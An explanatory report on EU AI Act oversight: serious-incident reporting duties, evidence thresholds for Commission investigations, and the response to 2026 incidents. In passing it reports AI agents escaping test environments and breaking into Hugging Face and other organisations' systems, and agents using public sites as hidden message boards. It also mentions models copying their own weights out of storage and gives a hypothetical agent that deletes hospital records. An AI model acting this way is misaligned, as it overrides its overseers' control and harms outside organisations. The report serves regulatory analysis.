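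Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside frontier labs, according to *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026). Martino Lena thinks access is necessary but not enough, because providers still decide what "safe" means, which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them.

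She also argues that providers don't have to disclose such choices as decisions, which is only partly true for signatories of the Code. They must explain in the Model Report how they decided to proceed with a model, and record the key decisions in their risk assessment so that the AI Office can request them. But each provider describes its decisions in its own terms, so the Office would still struggle to compare companies' reasons for ending their tests.

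## Who has to be told when a model causes a serious incident?

The developer of a model with systemic risk has to tell the AI Office and sometimes national authorities. If the harm comes from a high-risk AI system, its provider has to tell the authority in the country where the harm occurred, although that duty has little effect before December 2027. A hospital, bank or software company involved in the same event may also have to report it under other laws.

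### What counts as a serious incident

Under the AI Act, an incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

Of the harms that make an event a serious incident, only the disruption of infrastructure has to be irreversible. If an AI agent shut down a regional power grid and the operator restored it within an hour, the disruption probably wouldn't qualify. The event would still be a serious incident if the outage killed someone who depended on a home ventilator.

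The definition also covers harm that an AI system causes indirectly, through other people or machines. For example, a scheduling tool can seriously harm a patient by delaying an urgent scan until the following month.

The Commission published draft guidance on these terms in September 2025. Under the draft, companies assessing environmental harm should consider the original condition of the site and the duration, extent and reversibility of the damage, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*. The guidance applies only to providers of high-risk systems and expressly excludes the separate reporting duty of model providers (European Commission, 2025).

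Model providers can turn to the Code of Practice, which counts mental harm as harm to health. It also sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, the theft of a model's weights and cases in which a model copies its own weights out of storage. Such a breach isn't one of the Act's four outcomes, and the Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority. A developer whose weights were stolen by hackers could therefore argue that no serious incident had happened until somebody used the weights to cause harm. The argument is weak, since the theft of a valuable model could itself count as serious harm to property, but it would give a reluctant developer an excuse to delay reporting.

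### Two channels and their deadlines

Article 55 of the AI Act, in the text reproduced by activeMind.legal, requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities. The article sets no deadline in days. The Code does, but only for its signatories, so a company such as Meta, which has not signed it, has to meet only the general standard. The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, and its fields match the information the Code requires, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

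Under Article 73, providers of high-risk systems normally report to the market surveillance authority of the member state where the incident occurred. If the exact place is unknown, they should use the business location of the deployer (the organisation using the system), according to the draft guidance.

The deadlines below come from the Code's safety chapter, as published by the Future of Life Institute, and from the European Commission's *Article 73* page.

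| Type of harm | Code of Practice: first report | Article 73: report |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | No separate category |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |
| Breach of obligations protecting fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days, or 2 for a "widespread infringement", which affects people in several member states |

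These are maximum periods. Under Article 73, a provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and the incident. The Code also covers cases where there is reasonable suspicion of a link, and allows later reports in exceptional circumstances.

The deadlines are almost identical in length but start at different times. Article 73 counts from when the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident, while the Code counts from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. If a developer hears about a serious failure on day 1 and finds out on day 20 that its model was involved, a two-day deadline under the Code ends on day 22.

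The first report under the Code covers the dates, the harm and the people affected, the chain of events, the model and the evidence of its involvement. It also includes the developer's response and any action the developer recommends to the authorities. The analysis of the cause, including the inputs and outputs that led to the harm, can follow later. The developer must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. An incident is resolved when the developer has taken measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to deal with the related systemic risks.

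Article 73 lets providers start with an incomplete report and sets no deadlines for later ones. Providers must investigate the incident without delay. The national authority has seven days after receiving the report to take appropriate measures, and must notify the Commission of the incident immediately, whether or not it takes any.

Providers of high-risk systems must also inform the authorities before changing a system in a way that might affect a later investigation of the causes. The Code has no such rule for models, so a developer can fix a dangerous model at once. That may protect other users, but it could also change the evidence before the AI Office knows there is anything to examine. The developer must keep its records for at least five years.

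Article 73 has almost nothing to apply to until December 2027, when the first of the rules that determine which systems are high-risk start. The July 2026 amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postpones those rules but doesn't list Article 73 among the provisions it postpones. Systems already on the market by the relevant date generally remain outside the rules unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

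### Reports under other laws

Four other EU laws can require reports about the same event. Their deadlines are much shorter because the reports are meant to help authorities contain an attack or protect people whose data is at risk.

| Law | Who reports | What they report | First deadlines | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 Directive (network security) | Essential and important organisations, such as large hospitals | Significant incidents | Early warning within 24 hours, fuller notice within 72 | National cyber response team or cybersecurity authority |
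| Cyber Resilience Act (product security) | Manufacturers of software and connected devices | Actively exploited flaws and severe security incidents | Early warning within 24 hours, fuller notice within 72 | National cyber response team and ENISA |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | The organisation responsible for the data | Breaches of personal data, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours | Data protection authority |
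| Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | Major computer incidents | 4 hours after classifying the incident as major, and at most 24 hours after becoming aware of it | Financial supervisor |

The reporting duties of the Cyber Resilience Act are the newest and started on 11 September 2026. They cover the security of products, so they may not apply when an AI agent makes a harmful mistake without any security failure. The Act also does not cover many purely online services.

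The AI Act avoids some duplicate reporting. If another law imposes equivalent reporting duties on the provider of a high-risk system in a sensitive field, Article 73 requires the provider to report only breaches of fundamental rights. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* gives discriminatory loan approvals as an example of such a breach in finance. If a bank's AI system failed and blocked payments for a day, the bank would report the failure under DORA alone.

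In November 2025, the Commission proposed a single online entry point, run by ENISA, for reports under NIS2, the GDPR, DORA and some other laws. The proposal was part of the Digital Omnibus package but in a separate bill from the changes to the AI Act, so the AI law adopted in July 2026 doesn't create the entry point. That law amends only the AI Act and the EU's rules on aviation and machinery. Even if adopted as drafted, the entry point wouldn't take serious-incident reports under the AI Act. A hospital would have fewer forms to fill in, but the AI Office wouldn't automatically receive copies of its reports.

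### Example: an agent damages a hospital's records

Suppose a large hospital in Porto uses an AI agent to manage appointments and remove old files. A German software company built the agent on a frontier model from an American developer that has signed the Code. One night, the agent misinterprets an instruction and deletes the appointment database and its backups. Staff discover the damage at 8:00 on Monday 1 March 2027. The hospital cancels operations for three days and rebuilds most of the records by hand, but some are permanently lost.

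The European Commission considers the AI Act's definitions of systems and models broad enough to cover agents. The American developer therefore has duties for its model, even though another company built the product.

| Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital, under NIS2 | Portuguese cyber response team or authority | Early warning by 8:00 on 2 March, fuller notice by 8:00 on 4 March |
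| The hospital, under the GDPR | Portuguese data protection authority | 8:00 on 4 March |
| The software company, if the Cyber Resilience Act applies and it hears of the damage at noon on 3 March | German cyber response team and ENISA | Early warning by noon on 4 March, fuller notice by noon on 6 March |
| The model developer, if it learns on 15 March that its model was involved | AI Office and, as applicable, national authorities | 17 March for an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or 30 March for serious harm to health or property |

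The GDPR applies even though nobody stole anything, because the accidental loss of personal data is also a breach. The hospital must also tell the patients if the loss puts them at high risk, for instance because doctors no longer know who was due for urgent treatment.

The developer's deadline depends on how it interprets the damage. It could consider the disruption irreversible because the records were lost, or reversible because the hospital was able to operate again after three days. If it chose reversible, it would have until 30 March to report, provided it accepted that the lost data was serious harm to property or that a patient had suffered serious harm. If it accepted neither, it might not report at all.

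Even on the strictest reading, the AI Office would hear from the developer 15 days after the hospital's early warning was due, because the hospital and the software company took that long to trace the failure to the model. Under the Code, developers should look for incidents themselves in police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. They should also tell users and companies that build on their models how to report problems. But the Code does not require the hospital or the software company to use those reporting channels.

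The Portuguese authorities wouldn't necessarily speed things up. The hospital's reports would probably name the German company and its product, but might not mention the model. Under NIS2, a national authority has to inform ENISA and other affected countries when an incident crosses borders. If an incident affects only one country, ENISA may receive only the anonymised summary that member states send every three months. The developer may know only that a customer in Germany had a problem on a certain date. Without a shared reference number, officials in Brussels and Lisbon could each have part of the information and not realise that it was about the same event.

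Even specialists can find it difficult to trace an incident to its source. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later (Perez, 2026, *The Law of Stop*). A hospital with a small IT department would probably take longer to find the source.

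If the same failure happened in 2028, Article 73 would help only if the agent was a high-risk system. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, conclude that most agents are AI systems under the Act but not necessarily high-risk ones. An agent that arranges appointments probably isn't, whereas one that decides how urgently emergency patients need treatment is on the Act's list. For that kind of agent:

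- If it isn't a medical device, the German company would have at most two days to report an irreversible disruption to the Portuguese market surveillance authority, which would have to notify the Commission immediately. The AI Office could hear about the failure within the week, even if nobody had yet traced it to the model.
- If it is a medical device, Article 73 would require a report only of a breach of fundamental rights. Medical device law has its own procedure for other harm.
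- If the American developer had built the agent as well as the model, and it isn't a medical device, the report would go straight to the AI Office. The Office would then have to inform the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based.

Under that last rule, the information can go to a country other than the one where the harm occurred. If the developer's representative is in Dublin, the AI Office has to inform the Irish authority, but the amendment doesn't expressly require it to inform the Portuguese one. A sensible official would do so anyway, and the hospital's own reports would still go to Portuguese authorities under other laws. Lawmakers could easily fix this by adding the country where the harm occurred to the rule.

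### Which events could go unreported?

The developer first decides whether its model was involved and whether the harm was serious. It has reasons to answer no, since a report can lead to questions from the AI Office, bad publicity and lawsuits. To reduce that fear, the Code's recitals state that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but this doesn't protect the developer from a claim by the hospital. The threat of a fine for failing to report encourages reporting, and is most convincing when the AI Office can learn about the incident from somebody else. This is another reason to connect the AI Office's reports with those under NIS2 and the GDPR.

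Developers mostly don't have to report **near misses**, which the Code defines as situations in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Suppose an engineer in Porto had noticed the agent deleting the first backup and switched it off. Because no serious harm occurred, the developer wouldn't have to report it under the Code's incident rules, even if the same agent was running in 50 other hospitals. It would have to include near-miss data in a report only after a serious incident, and only if it had detected a pattern probably connected to that incident.

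EU aviation law is stricter. It requires pilots, air traffic controllers and others to report certain dangerous events within 72 hours, including some in which nobody was hurt. A similar rule for AI would need a narrow definition of a reportable event, because a popular model may produce thousands of harmless errors every hour. The rule could reasonably start with cases in which a model got past a safeguard and only human intervention or luck prevented one of the four outcomes.

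**Causation** is hard to establish when several companies control parts of the same product. In the hospital example, the cause could be the model, the German company's instructions to it, the permissions the hospital granted, or a combination. Gardhouse and colleagues call this a problem of "many hands". They argue that agents widen the gaps in what developers, system providers and users know about each other's work, and that duties based on disclosure by providers don't solve the problem. Two of the three work at The Future Society, one of the groups that called in November 2026 for the EU to verify what providers declare.

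The Code's recitals also acknowledge that information about an incident is often dispersed, and that companies may have lost or overwritten it by the time they learn what happened. They therefore call on developers to keep track of relevant information before an incident occurs. How much this helps depends on what the developer can see. If the German company runs the agent on its own servers and deletes its logs after a week, the American developer may have the requests its model received but no record of the files the agent deleted.

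Some harm is visible only in statistics. For example, 108 hospitals, four in each member state, might each have one serious data failure a year on average. If they all adopted the same agent and the yearly total rose from about 108 to 140, the increase would be unlikely to be due to chance. But a national authority would see about five failures instead of four and have no reason to suspect the agent. Even with all the reports in one place, it might be impossible to tell which 32 failures the agent had caused.

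Individual incident reports can reveal such a pattern only if they name the agent and the underlying model consistently and someone combines them. In its draft guidance, the Commission aims to align reports on high-risk systems with the common framework of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries that also runs a monitor of AI incidents. That would make reports easier to compare across borders, but it wouldn't identify the underlying model if a report left it out.

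### Complaints, downstream companies and whistleblowers

The AI Office has also opened channels for people who have no duty to report. They include a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for downstream providers (companies that build products on someone else's model), according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

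A complaint, unlike an incident report, alleges that someone broke the rules. Serious incidents and breaches can each occur without the other. Under Article 85 of the AI Act, anyone with grounds to believe that a company has infringed the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority. For the systems that the AI Office supervises, the July 2026 amendment lets the Office use its powers in response to such a complaint even before it opens a formal investigation.

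In the Porto case, the German company could complain under Article 89 if it thought the American developer had concealed a known weakness. The article gives downstream providers the right to complain about a model's provider, but they have to give reasons, describe the facts and identify the rules they think the provider broke. A small company may have little proof, since the developer holds the test results, and may hesitate to accuse the supplier of the model its whole product depends on.

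Employees are better placed to report what never appears in an incident report, including near misses and disagreements about whether an event was serious. The Code's examples of a healthy risk culture include telling workers about the company's whistleblower policy every year and not retaliating against anyone who gives authorities information about systemic risks that they have reasonable grounds to believe is true. Signatories don't have to adopt every example.

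The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter thought existing legal protection for whistleblowers was too limited. When the Code appeared in July 2025, they recommended a dedicated AI Office channel that would allow anonymous communication and give whistleblowers the same rights as national channels, including deadlines for a response. Under the EU's whistleblower directive, national authorities normally have to acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. An employee who reports a breach and sees no appropriate action in that time can go to the press and keep the directive's protection against retaliation.

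## How much evidence does each step of an investigation require?

The Commission doesn't need evidence of wrongdoing to ask a provider for information. Before it can fine the provider for breaking a rule, it has to find that the provider did so intentionally or negligently. The steps in between have tests such as "reason to suspect", which the AI Act doesn't define and no court has interpreted yet. The best guide to their meaning is a series of judgments on the Commission's competition investigations, in which companies have often argued that the Commission had too little evidence to search their offices.

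### The test for each step

| Step | Test | Whom the Commission must consult or inform | What the provider can contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | "necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance" | Nobody | Relevance of the questions, deadline |
| Qualified alert (Article 90) | "reason to suspect" a concrete risk, or that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk | Informs the AI Board before acting on the alert | No express right to contest the alert, only the steps that follow |
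| Evaluation (Article 92) | Information is "insufficient", or the aim is "to investigate systemic risks" | Consults the AI Board | Need for access, its extent, deadline, choice of experts |
| Required measures (Article 93) | "necessary and appropriate"; to reduce a systemic risk, also a "serious and substantiated concern" | Nobody, unless the case began with an alert | Grounds and proportionality, normally at a hearing beforehand |
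| Interim measures (Regulation 2026/1755) | Urgency, and a "prima facie finding" of an infringement | Nobody | Urgency, the finding, perhaps the power itself |
| Fine (Article 101) | Provider acted "intentionally or negligently" | Nobody beforehand | Facts, fault and amount |

A **request for information** requires the least evidence. Under Article 91, the European Commission has to state what it wants and why it needs it, but doesn't have to give grounds for suspecting the company. It can also send a request on behalf of the scientific panel, if the panel gives good reasons and needs the information for its work.

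The first requests, sent on 29 August 2026, show how little evidence the Commission needs to make one. According to Mondaq, one set went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training content or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Anyone could see that the summaries were missing. Another set asked about safety, external evaluations and the monitoring of released models, and Mondaq doesn't mention any suspected breach that prompted it.

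For a **qualified alert**, "reason to suspect" means the panel needs facts that point to a problem, but not proof. *Article 90* requires the panel to describe those facts and explain its reasoning. The risk also has to be concrete and identifiable. A general worry that a model could help criminals wouldn't be enough, but a demonstration that it could take over a common type of industrial controller probably would be. The European Commission may use its powers after an alert but doesn't have to.

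The Commission can conduct an **evaluation** in two cases. The first is when the provider's information is insufficient, meaning it leaves a question about compliance unanswered. This can happen even if the provider cooperated fully, since some questions can only be answered by testing the model. The second is an inquiry into systemic risks, which covers only models with systemic risk. It doesn't require an earlier request for information. It doesn't strictly require an alert either, because the European Commission's text allows such inquiries "in particular" after one.

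The test the Commission must meet before requiring a measure depends on the measure. To make a provider reduce a systemic risk, it needs a "serious and substantiated concern". "Serious" describes the possible harm, and "substantiated" means that evidence supports the concern. Under Article 93, the evidence must come from an evaluation under Article 92, so a university's test results wouldn't be enough by themselves.

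Oddly, Article 93 lets the Commission order a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which contain duties for ordinary general-purpose models, but doesn't mention Article 55, which contains the extra duties for models with systemic risk. If a provider skipped the adversarial tests that Article 55 requires, the Commission would have to fine it or find another ground for an order. Even withdrawing a model from the market, the harshest measure, only has to be "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably still expect strong evidence, because EU law requires every measure to be proportionate.

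A **fine** requires proof of fault. A provider acts intentionally if it knowingly declares too little training compute, and negligently if it gets the figure wrong because it didn't keep the records a careful company would have kept. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the same maximum of 3% of turnover for breaking the rules, withholding information, refusing access and ignoring a required measure. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% of turnover or 7.5 million euros for withholding information or refusing access, but the official text doesn't support this.

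### Interim measures and their uncertain basis

Interim measures let the Commission act before it completes its case. It can keep a model off the market if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects. A "prima facie finding" means the evidence points to an infringement at first sight, before the provider has had a full chance to rebut it.

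Evidence that a model is dangerous doesn't by itself show that its provider broke the rules. Suppose a provider discovers that its new model can disable hospital networks, reports this promptly and has followed every rule. The situation is clearly urgent, but there is no obvious infringement. The Commission would have a much better case for one if the provider had known about the ability for two months and left it out of its risk assessment.

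The power to order interim measures appears in the European Commission's implementing regulation but not in Articles 90 to 93 or Article 101 of the AI Act. The Act authorised the Commission to set rules on how it conducts evaluations and on the procedure for fines. Under EU law, an implementing act can fill in the details of a law but can't add new substance to it. A provider could therefore argue that the Commission had given itself a power that lawmakers never granted.

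The Commission could reply that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model's sale, and that the regulation only sets out how to do so quickly. It could also cite Article 94 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, which gives model providers the procedural rights in the EU's market surveillance law. Those rights normally include a hearing before any measure, but in urgent cases the authority can hold it afterwards. The reply is plausible, though the Commission would be safer basing an urgent order on Article 93 as well.

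An American case shows why the grounds for an urgent order matter. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using two of its models. Anthropic couldn't sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Full access returned on 1 July. As Perez recounts, the government pointed to a way around the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic said the method was narrow and already known. In the EU, the Commission would have to state the exact grounds for such an order. To use interim measures, it would also have to identify an apparent infringement.

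### Lessons from competition inspections

In competition cases, Commission officials can search a company's offices unannounced and copy documents. The EU's courts have ruled on how much evidence the Commission needs before such a "dawn raid". The General Court hears challenges first, and the Court of Justice hears appeals.

The most general rule comes from a 1989 judgment involving the chemical company Dow Benelux (available in the legal database BAILII). The Court of Justice recognised protection against "arbitrary or disproportionate intervention" by public authorities as a general principle of European law. The principle covers intervention in any company's private activities, so it should also apply to a model evaluation.

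In *Roquette Frères* (2002), the Court of Justice decided how closely a national judge should examine the Commission's planned inspection. A court in Lille had authorised officials to enter a French company's premises and seize documents, according to the judgment on BAILII. The Court of Justice held that the national judge must check whether the planned measures are arbitrary or disproportionate but can't review their justification any further, according to the summary in *Roquette Freres SA v Directeur General de la Concurrence*. The Commission must explain its grounds for suspicion to the judge but doesn't have to hand over its evidence.

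The EU courts can examine that evidence themselves. In *Nexans* (2012), the General Court accepted that the Commission had reasonable grounds to suspect a cartel in high-voltage underwater and underground cables. But the inspection decision covered electric cables in general, so the court annulled the part about other cables. In a 2018 case about the Czech railway company České dráhy, evidence about prices on the Prague–Ostrava line didn't justify a search concerning other routes. These judgments are meant to prevent fishing expeditions, in which officials search for wrongdoing without a specific suspicion.

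In the French supermarket cases, including *Les Mousquetaires*, the Commission suspected several retailers of exchanging information about discounts and prices, and also about their future commercial strategies, according to Covington's *General Court partially annuls dawn raid decisions* (2020). The General Court found enough evidence for the first suspicion but not for the second. It rejected the retailers' broader argument that the inspection rules themselves were unlawful, according to DeBandt's *The General Court clarified the limits of the Commission’s powers*.

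The retailers won completely on appeal. According to the law firm Mayer Brown, the remaining suspicion rested on interviews for which the Commission had only internal summaries, without minutes or recordings. The Commission later closed the investigation without finding an infringement.

The courts don't always side with the company. In April 2025, the General Court rejected a challenge by Symrise, a fragrance maker that the Commission had inspected in 2023. Before the inspection, the Commission's evidence was mostly answers to information requests and a report based on public sources. Mayer Brown (2025) says the court considered this enough for reasonable grounds. The Commission can therefore build a suspicion without a leaked document or an insider.

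Two other cases are about information requests. In *Orkem* (1989), the Court of Justice ruled that the Commission can demand facts and existing documents, even if they help prove an infringement, but can't make a company give answers that amount to admitting one. In *HeidelbergCement* (2016), the Court annulled a long questionnaire because the Commission had described the suspected infringement too vaguely, even though it had been investigating for more than two years.

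### What carries over to AI models?

*Orkem* should carry over best to the AI Act, because providers also risk fines under the Act if they don't answer information requests. The Commission could ask how many chips a provider used in March and demand the logs. It couldn't demand an answer to "Why did you hide the second cluster from us?", because the provider couldn't answer directly without admitting that it had hidden the cluster. This limit hardly hinders the Commission, since the Act already requires providers to document their training, tests and incidents.

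The principle behind *Nexans* probably applies to evaluations too. If the Commission cites concern about a model's hacking ability, it can justify requesting a version with fewer safeguards and perhaps the model's weights, but it would struggle to justify requesting records of copyright negotiations in the same decision. It would have to describe its concern precisely, but could request more access if the first tests uncovered another problem.

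Article 91 requires a request to be necessary but doesn't require reasonable grounds for suspicion, so a provider can't defeat a request just by showing that nobody suspected it of anything. *HeidelbergCement* is therefore only partly relevant, though a court could still reject a request whose purpose was too vague for the provider to see why the questions mattered.

The recording rule in the supermarket cases also does not apply automatically, because it comes from a specific duty in competition law to record interviews. But the AI Office would be unwise to rely on a memo saying that "the model behaved dangerously in testing". If the Office kept the prompts, settings and outputs, the provider could repeat the test and a court could see what had happened.

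The inspection cases are most directly relevant to the AI systems that the AI Office supervises, mainly those that companies build on their own models. The July 2026 amendment, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, allows the Office to start an investigation if it has "reasonable grounds to suspect" non-compliance. The Office can also enter the company's premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. If national law requires a judge's approval, the judge checks that any coercive measures are "neither arbitrary nor excessive". The competition rule quoted in the *Casino* judgment on Lexploria, a legal research site, has almost the same wording, so judges will probably look to the competition cases for guidance.

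The Digital Services Act (DSA) is a closer comparison than competition law in one respect, because it also lets the Commission supervise large technology companies directly. Its investigative powers are much broader:

| Power | AI Act, for model providers | DSA, for very large platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Demand information from the company | Yes | Yes |
| Demand information from other businesses | Not expressly | Yes, if they may know about the suspected infringement |
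| Interview people | Not expressly | Yes, with their consent |
| Enter premises | Not expressly | Yes |
| Interim measures | In the implementing regulation | In the law itself |
| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher | 6% of turnover |

The second row matters most for training compute. Under the DSA, the Commission could question a supplier that knew something about a platform's suspected breach. Article 91 of the AI Act lets it request information only from the provider, so the Commission can't use it to make a cloud company hand over a customer's chip records.

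The DSA also gives some idea of how quickly cases move. Its main duties for the largest platforms took effect in August 2023, and the Commission opened a formal case against X within months. Christoph notes that none of the early cases produced a fine in the first year. X received its first fine, of 120 million euros, in December 2025, about two years after the case began.

### What could each kind of evidence support?

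The judgments suggest how far the Commission could get with a single piece of evidence. The table assumes that it has nothing else.

| Evidence | Request for information | Evaluation | Interim measures | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared compute far below an outside estimate | Yes | Yes, if the answers leave compliance unclear | No | No |
| Poor result in an outside laboratory's test | Yes | Yes, if it concerns a systemic risk | Rarely | No |
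| Incident report from a provider | Yes | Yes, if it suggests a systemic risk | Possibly | Only for a breach the report itself proves |
| Anonymous tip | Yes | Only if detailed and about a systemic risk | No | No |
| Press report | Yes | Only if detailed and about a systemic risk | No | No |

None of these could support an order to reduce a systemic risk, because Article 93 requires the Commission to evaluate the model first. A poor result from that evaluation could be enough, but the Commission would still need to show that the result was reliable and that the possible harm was serious at EU level.

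**A compute mismatch**, such as the 4.6-fold gap in the earlier example, is good evidence that something needs explaining, but it doesn't prove that the provider lied. Testing the model wouldn't settle whether it did. But giving false figures in its answer to the Commission would be an offence in itself, even if the original declaration was an honest mistake.

If the provider denies that its model belongs in the systemic-risk category, the Commission must settle the classification before it can rely on an inquiry into systemic risks. A qualified alert about the classification could help it do so.

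A poor evaluation result can justify further tests, but it doesn't prove that the provider broke the law, because the provider may have found, reported and properly controlled the dangerous ability. The result would point to an infringement if the provider's report claimed that careful tests had found no such ability, but an outside laboratory found it in an afternoon.

An incident report is stronger evidence of danger, but something other than the model may have caused the incident. The report itself can also be evidence of a breach. Suppose a provider reports on 30 June that its model contributed to a death, and attaches an email showing that it knew this on 2 May. The Commission would have good evidence that the provider reported late, even if it didn't know whether the provider could have prevented the death.

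An anonymous tip that "the company is hiding a dangerous model" gives the Commission little to check. A tip that names a data centre, gives the dates of a training run and describes a test result that management removed from a report is much more useful. The Commission could then request the original report without revealing that it had received a tip. It shouldn't demand the model's weights on the tip alone, unless the details already show why it needs to investigate a systemic risk.

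*Symrise* gives limited support for relying on press reports. The court accepted a report based on public sources together with answers to information requests, so it didn't decide whether a newspaper article would be enough by itself. A named witness or a published document would strengthen an article, but ten websites repeating the same anonymous claim would add almost nothing.

### The provider's safeguards

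Before the Commission can fine a provider, it has to send the provider preliminary findings that set out the alleged infringement. The provider then has at least 21 days to reply, in up to 50 pages plus annexes.

Before taking a measure under Article 93, the Commission must give the provider at least 10 working days to be heard, except in urgent cases. This rule comes from *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), the market surveillance law to which Article 94 refers. On a literal reading, "any measure, decision or order" includes a decision demanding access to a model, and perhaps even an information request. A hearing before an information request would be strange, because the provider can raise objections in its reply. The case for a hearing is much stronger when the Commission wants access to weights or source code. The optional structured dialogue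 could meet this requirement if the Commission told the provider about its plans at least 10 working days in advance.

The provider can see the Commission's file only after it receives the preliminary findings. Before then, it may not know whether the case began with a complaint, a tip or a routine check. Once it has access, it gets every document the findings mention, with confidential parts redacted. A limited number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can usually see the unredacted documents, but they can't share them with the provider.

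This arrangement protects competitors' secrets while letting someone on the provider's side check the evidence. It is riskier for whistleblowers, because an internal document could identify the employee who supplied it. In exceptional circumstances, the Commission can withhold a document even from the outside experts, or give them a redacted version, if disclosure would harm the person who supplied it more than it would help the defence.

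The Commission normally has five years from an infringement to impose a fine. If the infringement continues, the five years start when it ends. Each formal investigative step restarts the period, up to a total of ten years. For example, if a provider gave a false answer on 1 October 2026, the Commission could fine it until 1 October 2031. Another information request on the same matter in October 2030 would extend the deadline to October 2035. Further requests could extend it only to October 2036, not counting time spent in court.

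A provider can also challenge a fine at the EU's courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase it, so appealing over a weak argument is risky. Challenging an earlier step is less certain to work, because a company can normally sue only over acts with binding legal effects. An Article 91 request probably qualifies, since the provider must answer and can face a fine if it doesn't, but the article doesn't mention a right to court review. A lawsuit wouldn't suspend the duty to answer unless the court ordered it.

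If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it must close the case with a formal decision. It can reopen the case if the provider supplied misleading information, broke a binding commitment or significantly increased the model's systemic risks.

### Should the early threshold be low?

The main argument for a low threshold is that providers hold most of the evidence. If the Commission had to prove a suspicion before it could ask for training logs, it would often need those same logs as proof. Christoph also suggests asking every signatory of the Code of Practice how it meets its commitments. This would reveal weak practices before they became normal, and receiving a letter wouldn't make a company look guilty.

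A mistake also does much less harm at this stage, so a tip can justify an information request without justifying the withdrawal of a model. Suppose only one in ten tips is accurate. If the Commission responds to ten tips with information requests that each take 300 hours of staff time, it finds one problem and uses 3,000 hours. If it withdraws all ten models instead, it stops one harmful model and takes nine harmless ones away from their users.

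Perez's research gives some support to the concern about acting too late. He found that nobody had stopped the system in about 80% of 1,213 incidents of AI harm. But harm had occurred in all of these cases, so they can't show how often intervening early would have been a mistake. Where somebody could have stopped the system but didn't, Perez attributes this to a lack of legal authority or technical capacity, which a lower evidence threshold wouldn't necessarily fix.

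Critics can reply that an information request can itself harm a provider. Lawyers and engineers may need weeks to answer it, trade secrets can leak, and even a negligent error can lead to a large fine. These burdens are harder on small providers than on Google. The Commission could also send broad questions to every provider without suspecting any of them, then search the answers for something to pursue.

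The AI Office would also have to read all those answers. Christoph cites a report by Pour Demain that recommends having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. If 40 providers each sent 2,000 pages, the Office would receive 80,000 pages. An official who read 200 pages a day would need 400 working days to read them, without checking any of the claims.

The case for a low threshold is convincing for short, specific requests, especially for documents that providers must keep anyway. It is weaker for evaluations, because the Commission chooses the questions and so partly controls whether information is "insufficient". It could ask a vague question, receive a vague answer and then demand the model's weights. A good way to prevent this would be to make the Commission explain which question the documents couldn't answer and why less intrusive access wouldn't answer it either.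 The existing rules already give some support for this, because they require access to be appropriate to the evaluation's purpose.

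## How did EU oversight respond to the AI agent incidents of 2026?

The Commission responded mainly by asking AI companies for information. It sent its first formal requests in August 2026. In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had left their test environments and entered other organisations' systems. By 4 December it had not opened formal proceedings against either company, although it was reportedly preparing to. If it does, the companies can argue that the AI Act doesn't apply to models they are still testing.

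### The incidents and the reports to Brussels

Developers often test agents in a closed environment, which is supposed to keep them away from other people's computers. In 2026 that separation failed repeatedly. Four episodes matter most for the EU's response:

| Episode | How it became public | Did the company inform the AI Office? |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July | OpenAI disclosed its role in July | Yes |
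| Anthropic's models entered the systems of three organisations during tests | Anthropic disclosed it on 30 July | Yes |
| OpenAI agents used a German-language wiki from Graz, Austria, as a message board in the spring | OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September | Probably, on an unknown date |
| OpenAI agents used RubyGems, an online software registry, in May | Independent researchers revealed it on 11 September | It had filed no formal report by 18 September |

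OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their incidents before announcing them, according to officials quoted on 31 July in The Indian Express article *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The officials left open whether they would follow up more formally. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch and Bastians (2026) consider the Hugging Face break-in reportable under the Act but warn that future incidents may not be.

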